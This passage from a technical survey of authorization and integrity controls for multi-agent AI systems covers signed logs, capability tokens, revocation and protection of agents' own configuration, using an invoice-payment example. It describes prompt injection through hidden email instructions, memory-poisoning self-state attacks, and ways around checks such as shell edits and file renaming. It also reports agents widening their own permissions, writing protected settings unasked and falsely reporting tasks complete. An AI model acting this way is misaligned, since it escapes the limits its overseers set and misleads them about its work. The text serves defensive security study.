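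### Protecting stored records

Agents also share data through databases, files and logs. The simplest protection is to give each record a *single writer*. The database accepts changes to invoice records only from the reader's workload identity and changes to approvals only from the checker's. The other agents can read both. The database has to enforce these limits because the model may disregard an instruction in the coordinator's prompt not to change invoice records.

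An *append-only* store prevents even the reader from changing entries it has already written. If the reader discovers a mistake, it adds a correction that refers to the original, and both remain visible. This protects earlier entries if the reader is later compromised by prompt injection, but not from an administrator who controls the store.

A *hash chain* lets others detect such interference. For each new entry `m_i`, the store computes a hash from the previous hash and the entry:

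`h_i = H(h_{i-1} ‖ m_i)`

The symbol `‖` means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But computing a hash requires no secret key, so an administrator could change entry 40 and recompute the rest of the chain. To detect this, someone outside the store needs a trustworthy copy of a later hash. A separate service can provide one by signing the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals and sending the result to the agents that rely on the log.

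The chain is also vulnerable to *truncation*, the removal of entries from the end. Suppose entry 99 is the checker's approval of an invoice and entry 100 withdraws it. If an attacker deletes entry 100, the remaining 99 entries still form a valid chain, and the payer sees an approved invoice. A signed statement that the log had 100 entries exposes the deletion, but only if the payer has it. The payer can insist on a statement signed within the last minute, so that the attacker can hide only entries added after it was signed.

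To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an agent must also process every entry that follows. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster. The store hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single *root* hash remains. For four entries with hashes `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, the root is:

`H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))`

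To prove that the entry with hash `a` is in the log, the store supplies `b` and `H(c ‖ d)`. The payer computes `a` from the entry, combines it with these two values and compares the result with the signed root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof for a log of one million entries therefore needs 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar short proof can show that a newer log still contains all of an older one in the same order.

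SPIRE certificates typically expire within hours, but a company may need to check the signature on an invoice years later. To do so, it must keep the old public keys and be able to show that the signature existed before the certificate expired. A log entry with a trusted timestamp, covered by a signed root from the same period, provides that evidence.

### Summaries and translations

A signature over exact bytes fails verification after any change to the text, whether fraudulent or helpful. If the coordinator translates a German invoice record into English or condenses a long exchange with a supplier into three sentences, the original signature won't verify against the new text. Agents routinely do this kind of work, so a system that forbids every change would make them much less useful.

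One approach is to pass on the original by reference. The coordinator sends its summary with the hash and location of the reader's signed record. The payer's software fetches the record, checks the hash and signature, and takes the amount from the record. The payment will be the €1,840 in the record even if the summary lists €4,840. This protects the reader's output from alteration, but the payer needs access to the original, which may contain confidential information. If the payer's model reads the original text, it is also exposed to any instructions hidden there.

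Alternatively, the coordinator can sign the summary as its own output. The sender field then names the coordinator, and the input hashes identify the source documents. The payer can verify who wrote the summary and which sources the coordinator's software recorded, but not whether the summary is accurate. If the coordinator's model wrongly writes €4,840, the signature and input hashes are still valid, and someone can find the error only by comparing the summary with its sources.

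Whether to send a summary or the original depends on what the recipient will do with the text. A person who wants an overview of the week's correspondence can work with a signed summary and open the sources if something looks wrong. A payment requires the original, at least for the amount, the account and the invoice number. A2A messages can hold both text and structured data, so the coordinator could send a readable summary with the reader's unchanged record. The payer's code would then take these three values only from the record.

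The reader's record is a new output based on an email. Its signature proves that the reader produced the amount and account number, and its input hash identifies the email they came from. If the company has kept every summary, record and email, an auditor can follow these hashes from a payment back to the supplier's message. The auditor may then find that the reader misread the amount, or that it correctly copied a false bank account from a genuine email.

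## How authority is delegated without growing

The bank's payment service can check which program sent a request and that nobody altered it, but those checks don't establish that anyone gave the payer permission to make this payment. That permission starts with a person, here the company's finance manager, and reaches the payer through the coordinator, in a sequence of grants called a *delegation chain*. At each step, the recipient should get only the authority its part of the task requires, and never more than the grantor had.

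### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler (a program that translates source code) kept its usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no right to change. The compiler did have that right, so it overwrote the file.

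Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the user's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it could not specify which applied when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorizes its use. To receive debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

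The payer is in a similar position to the compiler. It has its own authority to call the bank, and it acts on account numbers from other people's emails. It is also easier to misuse, because the compiler only took a file name from its user, whereas almost any text can redirect an agent.

### Bearer tokens passed from agent to agent

Many web services authorize requests with a *bearer token*, a credential that works for whoever presents it. Suppose the finance manager's login gives the coordinator a token for the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank account. The coordinator forwards the token to the reader agent so that it can fetch new invoices. The reader needs only the mailbox, but it can now make payments too. An attacker who hides an instruction in a supplier's email can then use all of the finance manager's authority through the reader, or through any other agent that receives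 the token.

*CAPMAS* (2026) gives the example of agents that handle a company's projects but also inherit unrelated rights to personnel data, because both sets of rights are in one JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of statements about the holder. The signature doesn't prevent this, since nobody has altered the token.

A *capability token* lists the actions its holder may take. Narrowing that list each time the token changes hands is called *attenuation*. The hard part is letting any holder narrow a token while making it impossible to widen one.

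### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, solved this with a chain of HMAC values, the keyed tags described in the previous section. A *macaroon* consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called *caveats*, and one tag. The service that will receive the requests has a secret key `K` and computes the first tag from the identifier. Each further caveat uses the previous tag as its key:

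`s_0 = HMAC(K, id)`

`s_i = HMAC(s_{i-1}, caveat_i)`

The macaroon contains only the last tag. A holder with two caveats and `s_2` can add a third by computing `HMAC(s_2, caveat_3)`, without contacting the service. To remove the second caveat, the holder would need `s_1`, which isn't in the macaroon and is infeasible to compute from `s_2`. Editing a caveat fails for the same reason.

When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from `K` and compares the result with the tag. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding a looser one has no effect. If one caveat limits the amount to €1,840 and a later one limits it to €6,200, the limit remains €1,840.

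Birgisson and colleagues also allow *third-party caveats*, which require fresh proof from another service. The payment service could demand this proof from the company's approval system.

### The payer's permission through two hops

Suppose the payment service issues the finance manager a macaroon with the identifier `grant-58`, which covers the company's account. On the first hop, the manager's software adds four caveats and passes the macaroon to the coordinator:

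`s_1 = HMAC(s_0, "action = pay_invoice")`

`s_2 = HMAC(s_1, "amount <= 5000")`

`s_3 = HMAC(s_2, "payee = registered supplier")`

`s_4 = HMAC(s_3, "holder = payer")`

On the second hop, the coordinator's software adds three more for the invoice of €1,840 and passes the result to the payer:

`s_5 = HMAC(s_4, "invoice = 7731")`

`s_6 = HMAC(s_5, "amount <= 1840")`

`s_7 = HMAC(s_6, "time < 14:10")`

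If a hidden instruction now makes the payer request €4,840, the payment service refuses because the sixth caveat is false. The payer can't return to the €5,000 limit by deleting the last three caveats, because it has `s_7` and would need `s_4`. The coordinator has `s_4` and can narrow the permission and hand it on, but it can't pay anyone itself because the fourth caveat names the payer as the only permitted holder.

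Two weaknesses remain. The payer can submit the same payment twice before 14:10 and satisfy every caveat both times. A macaroon doesn't contain a record of its uses, so the service has to record that it has paid invoice 7731. A compromised coordinator can also leave out the last three caveats, which gives the payer authority to pay any registered supplier up to €5,000. Macaroons don't require a holder to narrow authority before passing it on, so the manager can rely only on the limits added on the first hop.

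In other designs, software outside the agents narrows their permissions. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), this software computes each agent's permissions as the overlap between what the previous agent had and what the new agent's role allows. A payer role's limit to registered suppliers would then apply even if the coordinator asked for broader permissions. *AgentCap* (2026) adds limits on use. A delegated token must name the same action and resource as its parent, may not have a larger call budget or a later expiry, and must have fewer remaining handovers. A token with two handovers left can therefore pass through at most two more agents. The gateway that receives the call tracks the remaining call budget.

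### Biscuit and OAuth token exchange

A service needs the shared key `K` to verify a macaroon, and with `K` it could also forge one. *AIP* (2026) therefore describes macaroons as suitable for simple cases inside a single trust domain, where everyone trusts all the verifiers.

*Biscuit* tokens use public-key signatures instead. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes them as a series of signed blocks containing facts, rules and checks in a small logic language. The issuer signs the first block and includes a new public key in it. The matching private key travels with the token, and the holder uses it to sign another block, which contains another new public key. The holder then replaces the old private key with the new one before passing the token on. The recipient can add a block but can't remove one, because it doesn't have the earlier private key. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify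 the token but not forge it.

*OAuth* is the most widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, and both MCP and A2A support it. Its tokens come from an *authorization server*. Under Jones, Nadalin and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, RFC 8693, an agent sends the server the token it has and asks for a different one, which may have a narrower scope. With *impersonation*, the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the user. With *delegation*, the token names both, and an `act` field can record the agents involved:

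`{"sub": "manager", "act": {"sub": "payer", "act": {"sub": "coordinator"}}}`

Here the payer is acting for the manager, and the coordinator acted before it. A related field, `may_act`, restricts who may act for whom.

A token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` fields, although *AIP* says it leaves no such record. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that RFC 8693 sets no common rules for preserving, extending and validating this record over several exchanges. The first version of their IETF draft says the earlier actors are listed for information only. A service therefore can't rely on the nested `coordinator` entry as proof that the coordinator approved the handover. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds similar inconsistency between token formats. Both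 proposals are individual drafts, not standards.

| | Who can narrow the token | Who can verify it | Contact with the issuer at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder | Services with the secret key | No |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key | No |
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server | Services that trust that server | Yes |

Having to contact the server is useful because the server receives every handover request and can refuse it or narrow its scope, even if the agent didn't ask for that. With macaroons and Biscuit, the company may learn of a handover only when someone uses the token.

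### Binding a token to its holder

A macaroon is still a bearer token unless something ties it to one program. The caveat `holder = payer` works only if the payment service can verify who is calling, and two OAuth standards offer ways to do this.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS to tie an access token to the payer's certificate. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token, and the payment service compares it with the certificate on the connection. A thief who copies the token doesn't have the certificate's private key and so can't open a connection with that certificate. When SPIRE replaces the certificate, the hash no longer matches and the payer needs a new token.

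RFC 9449, known as DPoP, works without client certificates. The token contains a hash of the payer's public key, and the payer signs a short proof with its private key for each request. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The proof can pass through a gateway that ends the TLS connection, but it doesn't cover the body of the request, so the gateway could change the amount without invalidating it. Protecting the output still requires the message signatures described earlier.

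Both methods stop a token from working elsewhere, but a hijacked payer can still use its own token, so binding complements attenuation and can't replace it.

### Testing frameworks and a broker

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how far common agent software meets these needs. They start from the untrusted-model assumption and consider four threats: an agent misled into misusing its authority, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. From these they derive eight requirements, and they checked which ones each product meets in its default configuration:

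| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every agent's authority is traceable to a grant by a human | No | Partly |
| 2. Each handover can only narrow authority | No | No |
| 3. Tokens work only for the program that received them | No | Partly |
| 4. Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes |
| 5. Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| 6. Revocation reaches the enforcement points promptly | No | Partly |
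| 7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a delegation chain | No | No |
| 8. Software outside the model makes the authorization decisions | No | Partly |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the language model and inspected the code of the other two. They based the MCP column on the July version of its specification. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks, so the results describe what a developer gets without extra work.

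The MCP column is less certain. In a second table in the same paper, which compares standards, MCP gets no credit for changing keys or for revocation, but partial credit for the log. It is more certain that MCP ties a token to one server, which limits the use of a stolen token, and that it has no mechanism for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a *broker*, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. An agent that wants to delegate asks the broker for a new token. The broker narrows the token to the subtask, binds it to the recipient's workload identity and gives it a short lifetime. Only the program a token belongs to may delegate it further. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and records the delegation chain. If the company revokes a token, all tokens derived from it also stop working.

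They compared the broker with a baseline in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to do:

- All four threats succeeded against the baseline and none against the broker.
- The broker resisted 11 attacks on its own design, including removing a condition, widening a token during an exchange and using the child of a revoked token.
- It accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens.
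- In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 with the baseline.
- A decision took about 2.6 microseconds, and issuing a narrower token about 5.4.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they built both the baseline and the broker. They tested them in a synthetic environment without a live language model and haven't released the code. Some of the results also follow from the setup. A baseline that gives every agent a token for everything will always expose all 8,100 actions, and random changes to a token have practically no chance of producing a valid HMAC. The tests mainly confirm that the broker works as designed. They don't measure how well a company would define its subtasks, and a sub-agent with an overly broad subtask could reach far more than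 1.5 actions.

One test against the broker succeeded, showing that a thief who can present the victim's workload identity can use the victim's stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a stated assumption rather than a flaw, since a bound token can't be more secure than the identity it is bound to. The assumption matters in practice because, as the section on identity explained, a command that an agent launches in its own container may be able to obtain the agent's SPIRE identity.

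### Restricting authority after an incident

A token can be valid, narrow and correctly bound even when another agent in the chain has been compromised. If the company discovers at 14:05 that an intruder controls the coordinator, the payer's token still works until 14:10. The compromise can also start below the coordinator, as when the reader agent opens an email with a hidden instruction and the coordinator then relies on the reader's report.

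Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model for both cases. It separates the most an agent may ever do through a given delegation chain, `D`, from what it may do at the moment, `E(t)`. The bound `D` can't exceed what each handover along the chain allowed, and a single rule links the two sets:

`E(t) ⊆ D`

Security events can shrink `E(t)`, and recovery can restore it, but never beyond `D`. The credentials themselves don't change.

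When an outside monitor reports an event at an agent, the decision point checks the report's source and age, then works out which part of the workflow depends on that agent. An event at the coordinator can restrict the payer, which comes later in the chain. An event at the reader can restrict what the coordinator does with that invoice, even though the coordinator delegated the work to the reader. Khan and Syed call the affected part a *branch*, and the company's policy puts it in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, the agents might be allowed only to read diagnostic files. Work on other invoices continues unless the policy links it to the event.

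In the worked example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, and C may read and write a resource. When A's condition deteriorates, C can still read but can no longer write, because the example policy applies A's condition only to writes. The decision point also refuses the write if the record of A's condition is missing or out of date. If C takes in untrusted content, it loses write access only on that branch.

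Khan and Syed state five properties and argue briefly for each: authority never exceeds `D`, a relevant event earlier in the chain can block the next request, each operation needs its own decision, missing information leads to refusal, and an event on one branch leaves unrelated branches unchanged. These properties follow from the rules if the monitor, the policy and the enforcement point all work correctly. Khan and Syed work through example decisions but report no measurements. The model doesn't detect compromises itself, so if nobody notices the hidden instruction in the reader's email, `E(t)` stays as large as before.

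Refusing requests when information is missing is harder to maintain than it sounds, because programmers often write software to keep working when a component fails. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes two such cases on a commercial AI platform. In one, the system failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently fell back to a login that covered the whole platform. In the other, it reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace although the restriction had never taken effect. Neither case involved an attacker, and engineers fixed both by making the request fail. Tallam works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI. Both cases come from a single system, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

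### Revocation delay

If the finance manager withdraws permission at 14:05, the effect depends on when the system checks that permission. Tallam distinguishes three policies. A check at the start of the workflow misses the withdrawal. A check at each access catches it but may leave a job half finished. A check before the system delivers its result can keep a report from reaching the wrong person, but cannot stop a payment that has already gone out.

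Short token lifetimes limit the delay, but agents can do a lot in a short time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) expresses the exposure as the agent's speed `v`, in operations per second, multiplied by the token's lifetime, or TTL. An agent that makes five calls per second with a ten-minute token could make 3,000 calls after its permission ends:

`v × TTL = 5 × 600 = 3,000`

The paper instead limits how many operations an agent can perform before its credential must be checked again. With a limit of `n = 10`, at most ten unauthorized calls can follow a revocation, however fast the agent works. Tallam cites a 120-fold reduction in unauthorized operations, though the factor depends on the values chosen for the agent's speed, the credential's lifetime and the operation limit. Even ten unauthorized calls may be too many for payments. A limit of one means checking every call, so the payment service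 must be able to reach an up-to-date list of revoked tokens.

Revocation conflicts with the main convenience of macaroons and Biscuit, which is that a service can verify a token without contacting anyone. Without that contact, it can't find out that someone has revoked the token. Birgisson and colleagues list several remedies, including lifetimes of only a few seconds and a third-party caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. The caveat restores the network contact that the design avoided, but only for the tokens that need it.

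### Combinations of permitted actions

Suppose an agent is allowed to update suppliers' bank details and to pay registered suppliers. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send money to anyone. Splitting them between two agents doesn't help if the same attacker can influence both. Attenuation can't rule out this combination, because each caveat applies to a single request.

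Muruaga addresses this by adding a list of forbidden combinations of actions to the permissions. Delegating authority can add entries to this list but never remove them. The enforcement point records the types of action that all agents in the chain have taken during a session, and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Some rules cover longer sequences, such as reading a document, saving a copy and sending the copy to a colleague. A later section covers such rules in general.

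If the coordinator gives ten agents a budget token for €5,000 each, no single token grants more than the one it came from, but together they allow €50,000. Muruaga's agents inherit the amount already spent along their chain, so they can't start again from zero. His proof compares agents along one chain, so the company would need a shared counter for agents that work in parallel.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome, provided the list is complete and the system considers requests one at a time. If the system checks simultaneous requests from two agents before recording either, both could pass.

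The first condition turned out to be important. InjecAgent is a public set of 1,054 test attacks on agents, 544 of which try to steal data. All of the thefts succeeded without protection, and none succeeded with the full list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The other 510 attacks try to cause direct harm, and 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because one permitted action with harmful values was enough. A payment of €1,840 to a thief's account is an attack of this type.

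In a second test, on the AgentDojo benchmark, Muruaga simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on how well the model resists manipulation. The success rate of attacks that send data or money out fell from between 75 and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment, from 90.5 to 12.1%. Much of this second improvement came from a separate check that compares each action with the declared task. Of the 18 attacks that got through, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task, and four exploited a missing pair.

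The protection also blocked useful work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them outright. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks himself, and the benchmarks are synthetic. One of his attacks succeeded by reading a document in one session and sending it in another, because each session starts with an empty history. An attacker who can wait for the payer's next task could use the same method.

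A list of forbidden actions may miss a related problem that Tallam calls *aggregation inference*, in which an agent combines sources the user is allowed to see and produces a result the user is not allowed to see. An agent could, for example, work out an employee's salary from a department's total and a list of everyone else's pay. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are harmless individually but together violate security policy, which succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. A company can prohibit known combinations of sources and record which sources contributed to each answer. The general problem remains unsolved, because the agent may discover new sources as it works and nobody can specify in advance what a language model will infer from them.

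## How an agent is kept from rewriting its own constraints

Capability tokens keep the payer from receiving more authority than the finance manager granted. But many limits are stored as settings, and the €5,000 limit may be a line in a file on the payer's own machine. If the payer can write to that file, it can raise the limit to €6,200, and the enforcement point will then apply the wrong limit.

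### Where constraints live

A company can put the same rule in several places, which differ in how easily the payer can change it:

| Place | The €5,000 limit there | Can the payer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence in the payer's instructions | It can disregard the sentence, and it can often edit instruction files on disk |
| Memory | A note from an earlier task | Yes, because it writes its own notes |
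| Configuration file | `max_payment: 5000` | Yes, if it has a configuration tool, a file tool or a shell (a tool that runs any command) |
| Policy engine | A rule in a separate service | Only with an administrator's login to that service |
| Operating system | A rule about which files and network addresses the payer's processes may use | Only with administrator rights on the machine |

Many rules exist only as instructions to the model. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. Of the 2,116 statements in these files, 64% required, prohibited or set conditions on an action. Software could check 83% of these rules by looking at files, commands or network connections, but only about a quarter of the checkable rules contained all the details needed to do so. For example, "Run the test suite before committing"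 doesn't identify the command that runs the tests.

### Constraint drift

A rule can also stop working even if nobody edits it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this *constraint drift*. It happens when agents summarize a conversation, delegate a task or call a tool, and the rule is lost before an agent acts.

Suppose the finance manager tells the coordinator to pay invoice 7731 only after the checker has approved it. The coordinator shortens this to "Invoice 7731, €1,840, with the checker" and passes it to the payer. The message no longer says that payment must wait for approval, so the payer may pay immediately. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines this problem, where an unresolved condition stays in the information the agents share but no longer works as a prerequisite.

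Long conversations weaken some rules more than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on a software operations task with three rules that required something, such as a status line, and five that prohibited something. The conversations contained only ordinary work, but as they grew, the models broke the prohibitions more often while still meeting the requirements. The difference was significant in three of the four models with data for each rule, and absent in Gemma 4 31B. An operator who saw the status line in every reply could easily conclude that the agent was still following all its rules.

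Reminding a model of its constraints can help. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model that had started to exceed a word limit complied again after a reminder. But a reminder is only more text for the model to interpret, and someone has to know when to send it.

Li and colleagues propose keeping safety rules as data outside the conversation and checking them before each critical action. They tested part of this idea on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. Without protection, 68.9% of the runs exposed forbidden data. A filter on the final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but total exposure was still 68.8% because the data also passed through messages between agents. Checking those messages, shared memory and the final answers reduced the total to 5.7%. Because the test only replayed recordings,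 it doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to the missing data.

### A check at the point of writing

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *What May an Agent Change About Itself?*, measured how often agents loosen their own limits during ordinary work. They were responding to an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent had no permission to write to the user's home directory. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations and created the file.

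The agent had a tool that could change its configuration without asking the user for confirmation. Under Hossain and Mahmud's rule, the agent may change *capability fields*, such as which tools it has, on request. It may not change *scope fields*, such as its writable directories, the people who may message it and the network address where it accepts requests. It also may not change *gate fields*, which control the enforcement mechanism and include the list of forbidden commands.

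Code inside the configuration tool enforces this rule for six protected fields. It also checks inside the values the agent writes, because a protected field can be nested within a permitted one. For five of the fields, it rejects every change, even one that would tighten the restriction, because it can't always determine whether a new list or address is narrower than the old one. A payment limit isn't among the six, but it should have the same protection as the list of forbidden commands, because both are restrictions that someone else placed on the agent.

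Hossain and Mahmud wrote 18 requests, all of which gave the agent permission to change its settings. Six *direct* requests named a protected change. Six *indirect* requests described a goal that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected field, such as calling the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The other six asked for permitted changes. The main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, received each request six times in most conditions. The table shows how often it attempted to write a protected value and how often the value was in the file afterwards:

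| Protection | Direct requests: attempted / saved | Indirect requests: attempted / saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 17 of 36 | 8 / 8 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the protected fields | 0 / 0 of 36 | 10 / 10 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the forbidden effects | 19 / 19 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming both | 1 / 1 of 18 | 3 / 3 of 18 |
| Check in the tool, neutral tool descriptions | 23 / 0 of 36 | 3 / 0 of 36 |
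| Check in the tool, normal tool descriptions | 25 / 0 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 35 |

Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases. On the wifi request, it opened the agent to the local network five times out of six, although the user hadn't mentioned that setting.

The prompts worked only against requests that used similar words. When the prompt named the fields, the model refused requests that also named them, but it still made the same changes when the user described a goal instead. When the prompt named the effects, the pattern reversed. Combining the two prompts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The check in the tool compares each write with the list of protected fields, so the wording of the request makes no difference.

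The check had no visible effect on permitted changes, which succeeded in 21 of 36 cases without protection and in 22 of 35 and 20 of 32 with it. But the model often failed at these changes for unrelated reasons, such as misunderstanding the configuration format, so the success rates are a poor measure of how much the check interferes with them.

### Why attempts count

Tests on two models, the second being Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, included 167 protected requests. No protected value reached the file, because the code refuses such writes. More informatively, the models attempted a protected write in 65 of the 167 cases.

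If no values were saved, the check may have blocked every attempt, or the models may never have tried. The agent software in the study came with a separate safety test of six web pages containing hostile instructions. The models never requested a forbidden action, so none occurred and the test didn't exercise the protection. Attempts also matter because someone may later use the same model with a tool that has no check.

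Both counts should come from the tool calls and the file, not from the agent's report. In *Agents of Chaos*, where 20 researchers interacted with agents over two weeks, several agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not.

Hossain and Mahmud's study gives only rough rates. It covers two models and a single agent, and doesn't test several agents working together. Each type of request has only six wordings, and repeated runs of the same wording aren't independent. The main model changed nothing in pilot runs where the user hadn't given permission to change settings. Because the users in the main test were cooperative, the results don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

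The guarantee covers only writes through the configuration tool. An agent with a shell can edit the file directly, and under the study's rules an agent may enable its own shell, which becomes available at the next start. Hossain and Mahmud looked for other ways around the check in 98 cases with more evasive requests. The model attempted a protected write 33 times, and none of the writes were saved. The shell was the only gap they found. Applying the same rule when the software loads the file would close it, but they haven't built that.

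### Files an agent must be able to write

The operating system can block a shell's writes because every change to a file on disk passes through it. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested five ways of protecting a file on Linux against six operations that change or remove it:

| Protection | Operations blocked | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file that the agent owns | 3 of 6 | Replace it, delete it, or restore write permission |
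| Read-only file that the administrator owns | 4 of 6 | Replace it or delete it |
| Immutable flag, AppArmor or Landlock | 6 of 6 | None in this test |

A read-only file can still be replaced, because replacing a file depends on the permissions of its directory. A payer that can't edit `limits.json` but can write to its directory could create a new file with a limit of €6,200 and rename it `limits.json`.

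The last three protections suit the limit file because the payer never needs to change it, but they don't suit the payer's memory, which it does need to update. The payer should be able to note that a supplier now sends invoices from a new address, but a hidden instruction can make it note that the finance manager has approved all invoices from that supplier. Chen and colleagues call this a *self-state attack*, in which an attacker uses an agent's legitimate write permission to corrupt the memory, instructions or configuration that shape its later behavior.

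Both notes come from the same program, go to the same file and use the same operation. If `a` is the attack, `ℓ` is the legitimate update and `π(x)` is what the protection knows about an operation `x`, then:

`π(a) = π(ℓ)`

A protection with only this information must allow both or refuse both. In the test, all three complete protections also blocked an approved update.

Attacks were also hard to distinguish from normal runs. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 normal runs. AIDE, which compares files before and after a run, flagged 52 of the attacks but also 32 of the normal runs. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of calls to the operating system, flagged all the attacks and 58 of the normal runs. A decision tree that used the size and timing of writes raised only three false alarms, but it could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 15. Logs showed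 which program had changed which file for both attacks and harmless updates, so that information did not distinguish them.

Recovery worked better. Backups kept under a separate account restored the agent's files after all eight attacks in the test. When the agent could reach the backups, an attack that destroyed them made recovery impossible. Someone still has to choose a backup from before the attack, and restoring it discards any legitimate notes the agent has written since.

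Chen and colleagues used a simplified version of the OpenClaw agent software and ran 20 of the 55 attacks directly instead of persuading a model to carry them out. Their detection rates may not apply to other systems, but the overlap between good and bad updates doesn't depend on the software. They suggest sending memory updates through a trusted program with more context, though they haven't built one.

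Hossain and Mahmud's software uses some of that context when it chooses which old conversations the agent can search. It leaves out tool output, messages the software wrote, and replies the agent gave after reading untrusted content. In a small test, an injected instruction appeared in the results of all three searches without these rules and in none with them. The rules don't help if the hostile text is in the user's own message. The decision point should therefore never take a payment limit from the agent's memory.

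### Permissions that can only shrink

Hossain and Mahmud let an agent give itself new tools on request. A stricter rule allows an agent to tighten its permissions but not to loosen them beyond what it inherited:

`new permissions ⊆ inherited permissions`

The symbol `⊆` means that everything on the left is also on the right. A payer with an inherited limit of €5,000 could lower it to €3,000 for a risky task and later return to €5,000, but it could never set €6,200. A hidden instruction could make the payer undo the €3,000 limit, so only the inherited limit provides real protection.

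ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, enforces this rule in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which handles file access, network connections and program starts. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel:

1. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the owner's rules. The agent can't write to either.
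2. ActPlane assigns the agent and every program it launches to a *policy domain*. A child domain, for example for a sub-agent, inherits all its parent's rules and can add its own: `policy(child) = policy(parent) + local rules`. Each added rule can only restrict the child further.
3. An agent that wants to change its rules submits the change to a checker in the kernel. The checker has a record of the inherited rules and rejects any change that would remove or weaken one.
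4. The checker also protects exceptions. If an inherited rule prohibits an action unless some condition holds, the agent can't add a label that falsely satisfies the condition.

The company could load a rule that blocks writes to `limits.json` from any program the payer starts, whether that is the configuration tool, a shell command or a script the payer wrote earlier. But Zheng and colleagues list writing and deleting among the file operations ActPlane monitors, not renaming. Renaming got around the read-only protection in Chen and colleagues' test, so the company should check whether it also gets around this rule before relying on it.

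Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, an AI agent produced two permitted sequences of actions and three forbidden ones, some of which hid the forbidden action in a script or a harmless-looking file. ActPlane led to the correct outcome in 75.8% of the 190 sequences, compared with 45.3 to 53.7% for four alternatives. It detected 77.2% of the violations, while three alternatives that check only tool calls detected 34 to 40%. It intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, mostly because a language model had translated a rule too broadly.

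When ActPlane blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation of why and how to comply. Without these explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent corrected its behavior in only 27 of the 114 forbidden sequences, compared with 86 when it received them.

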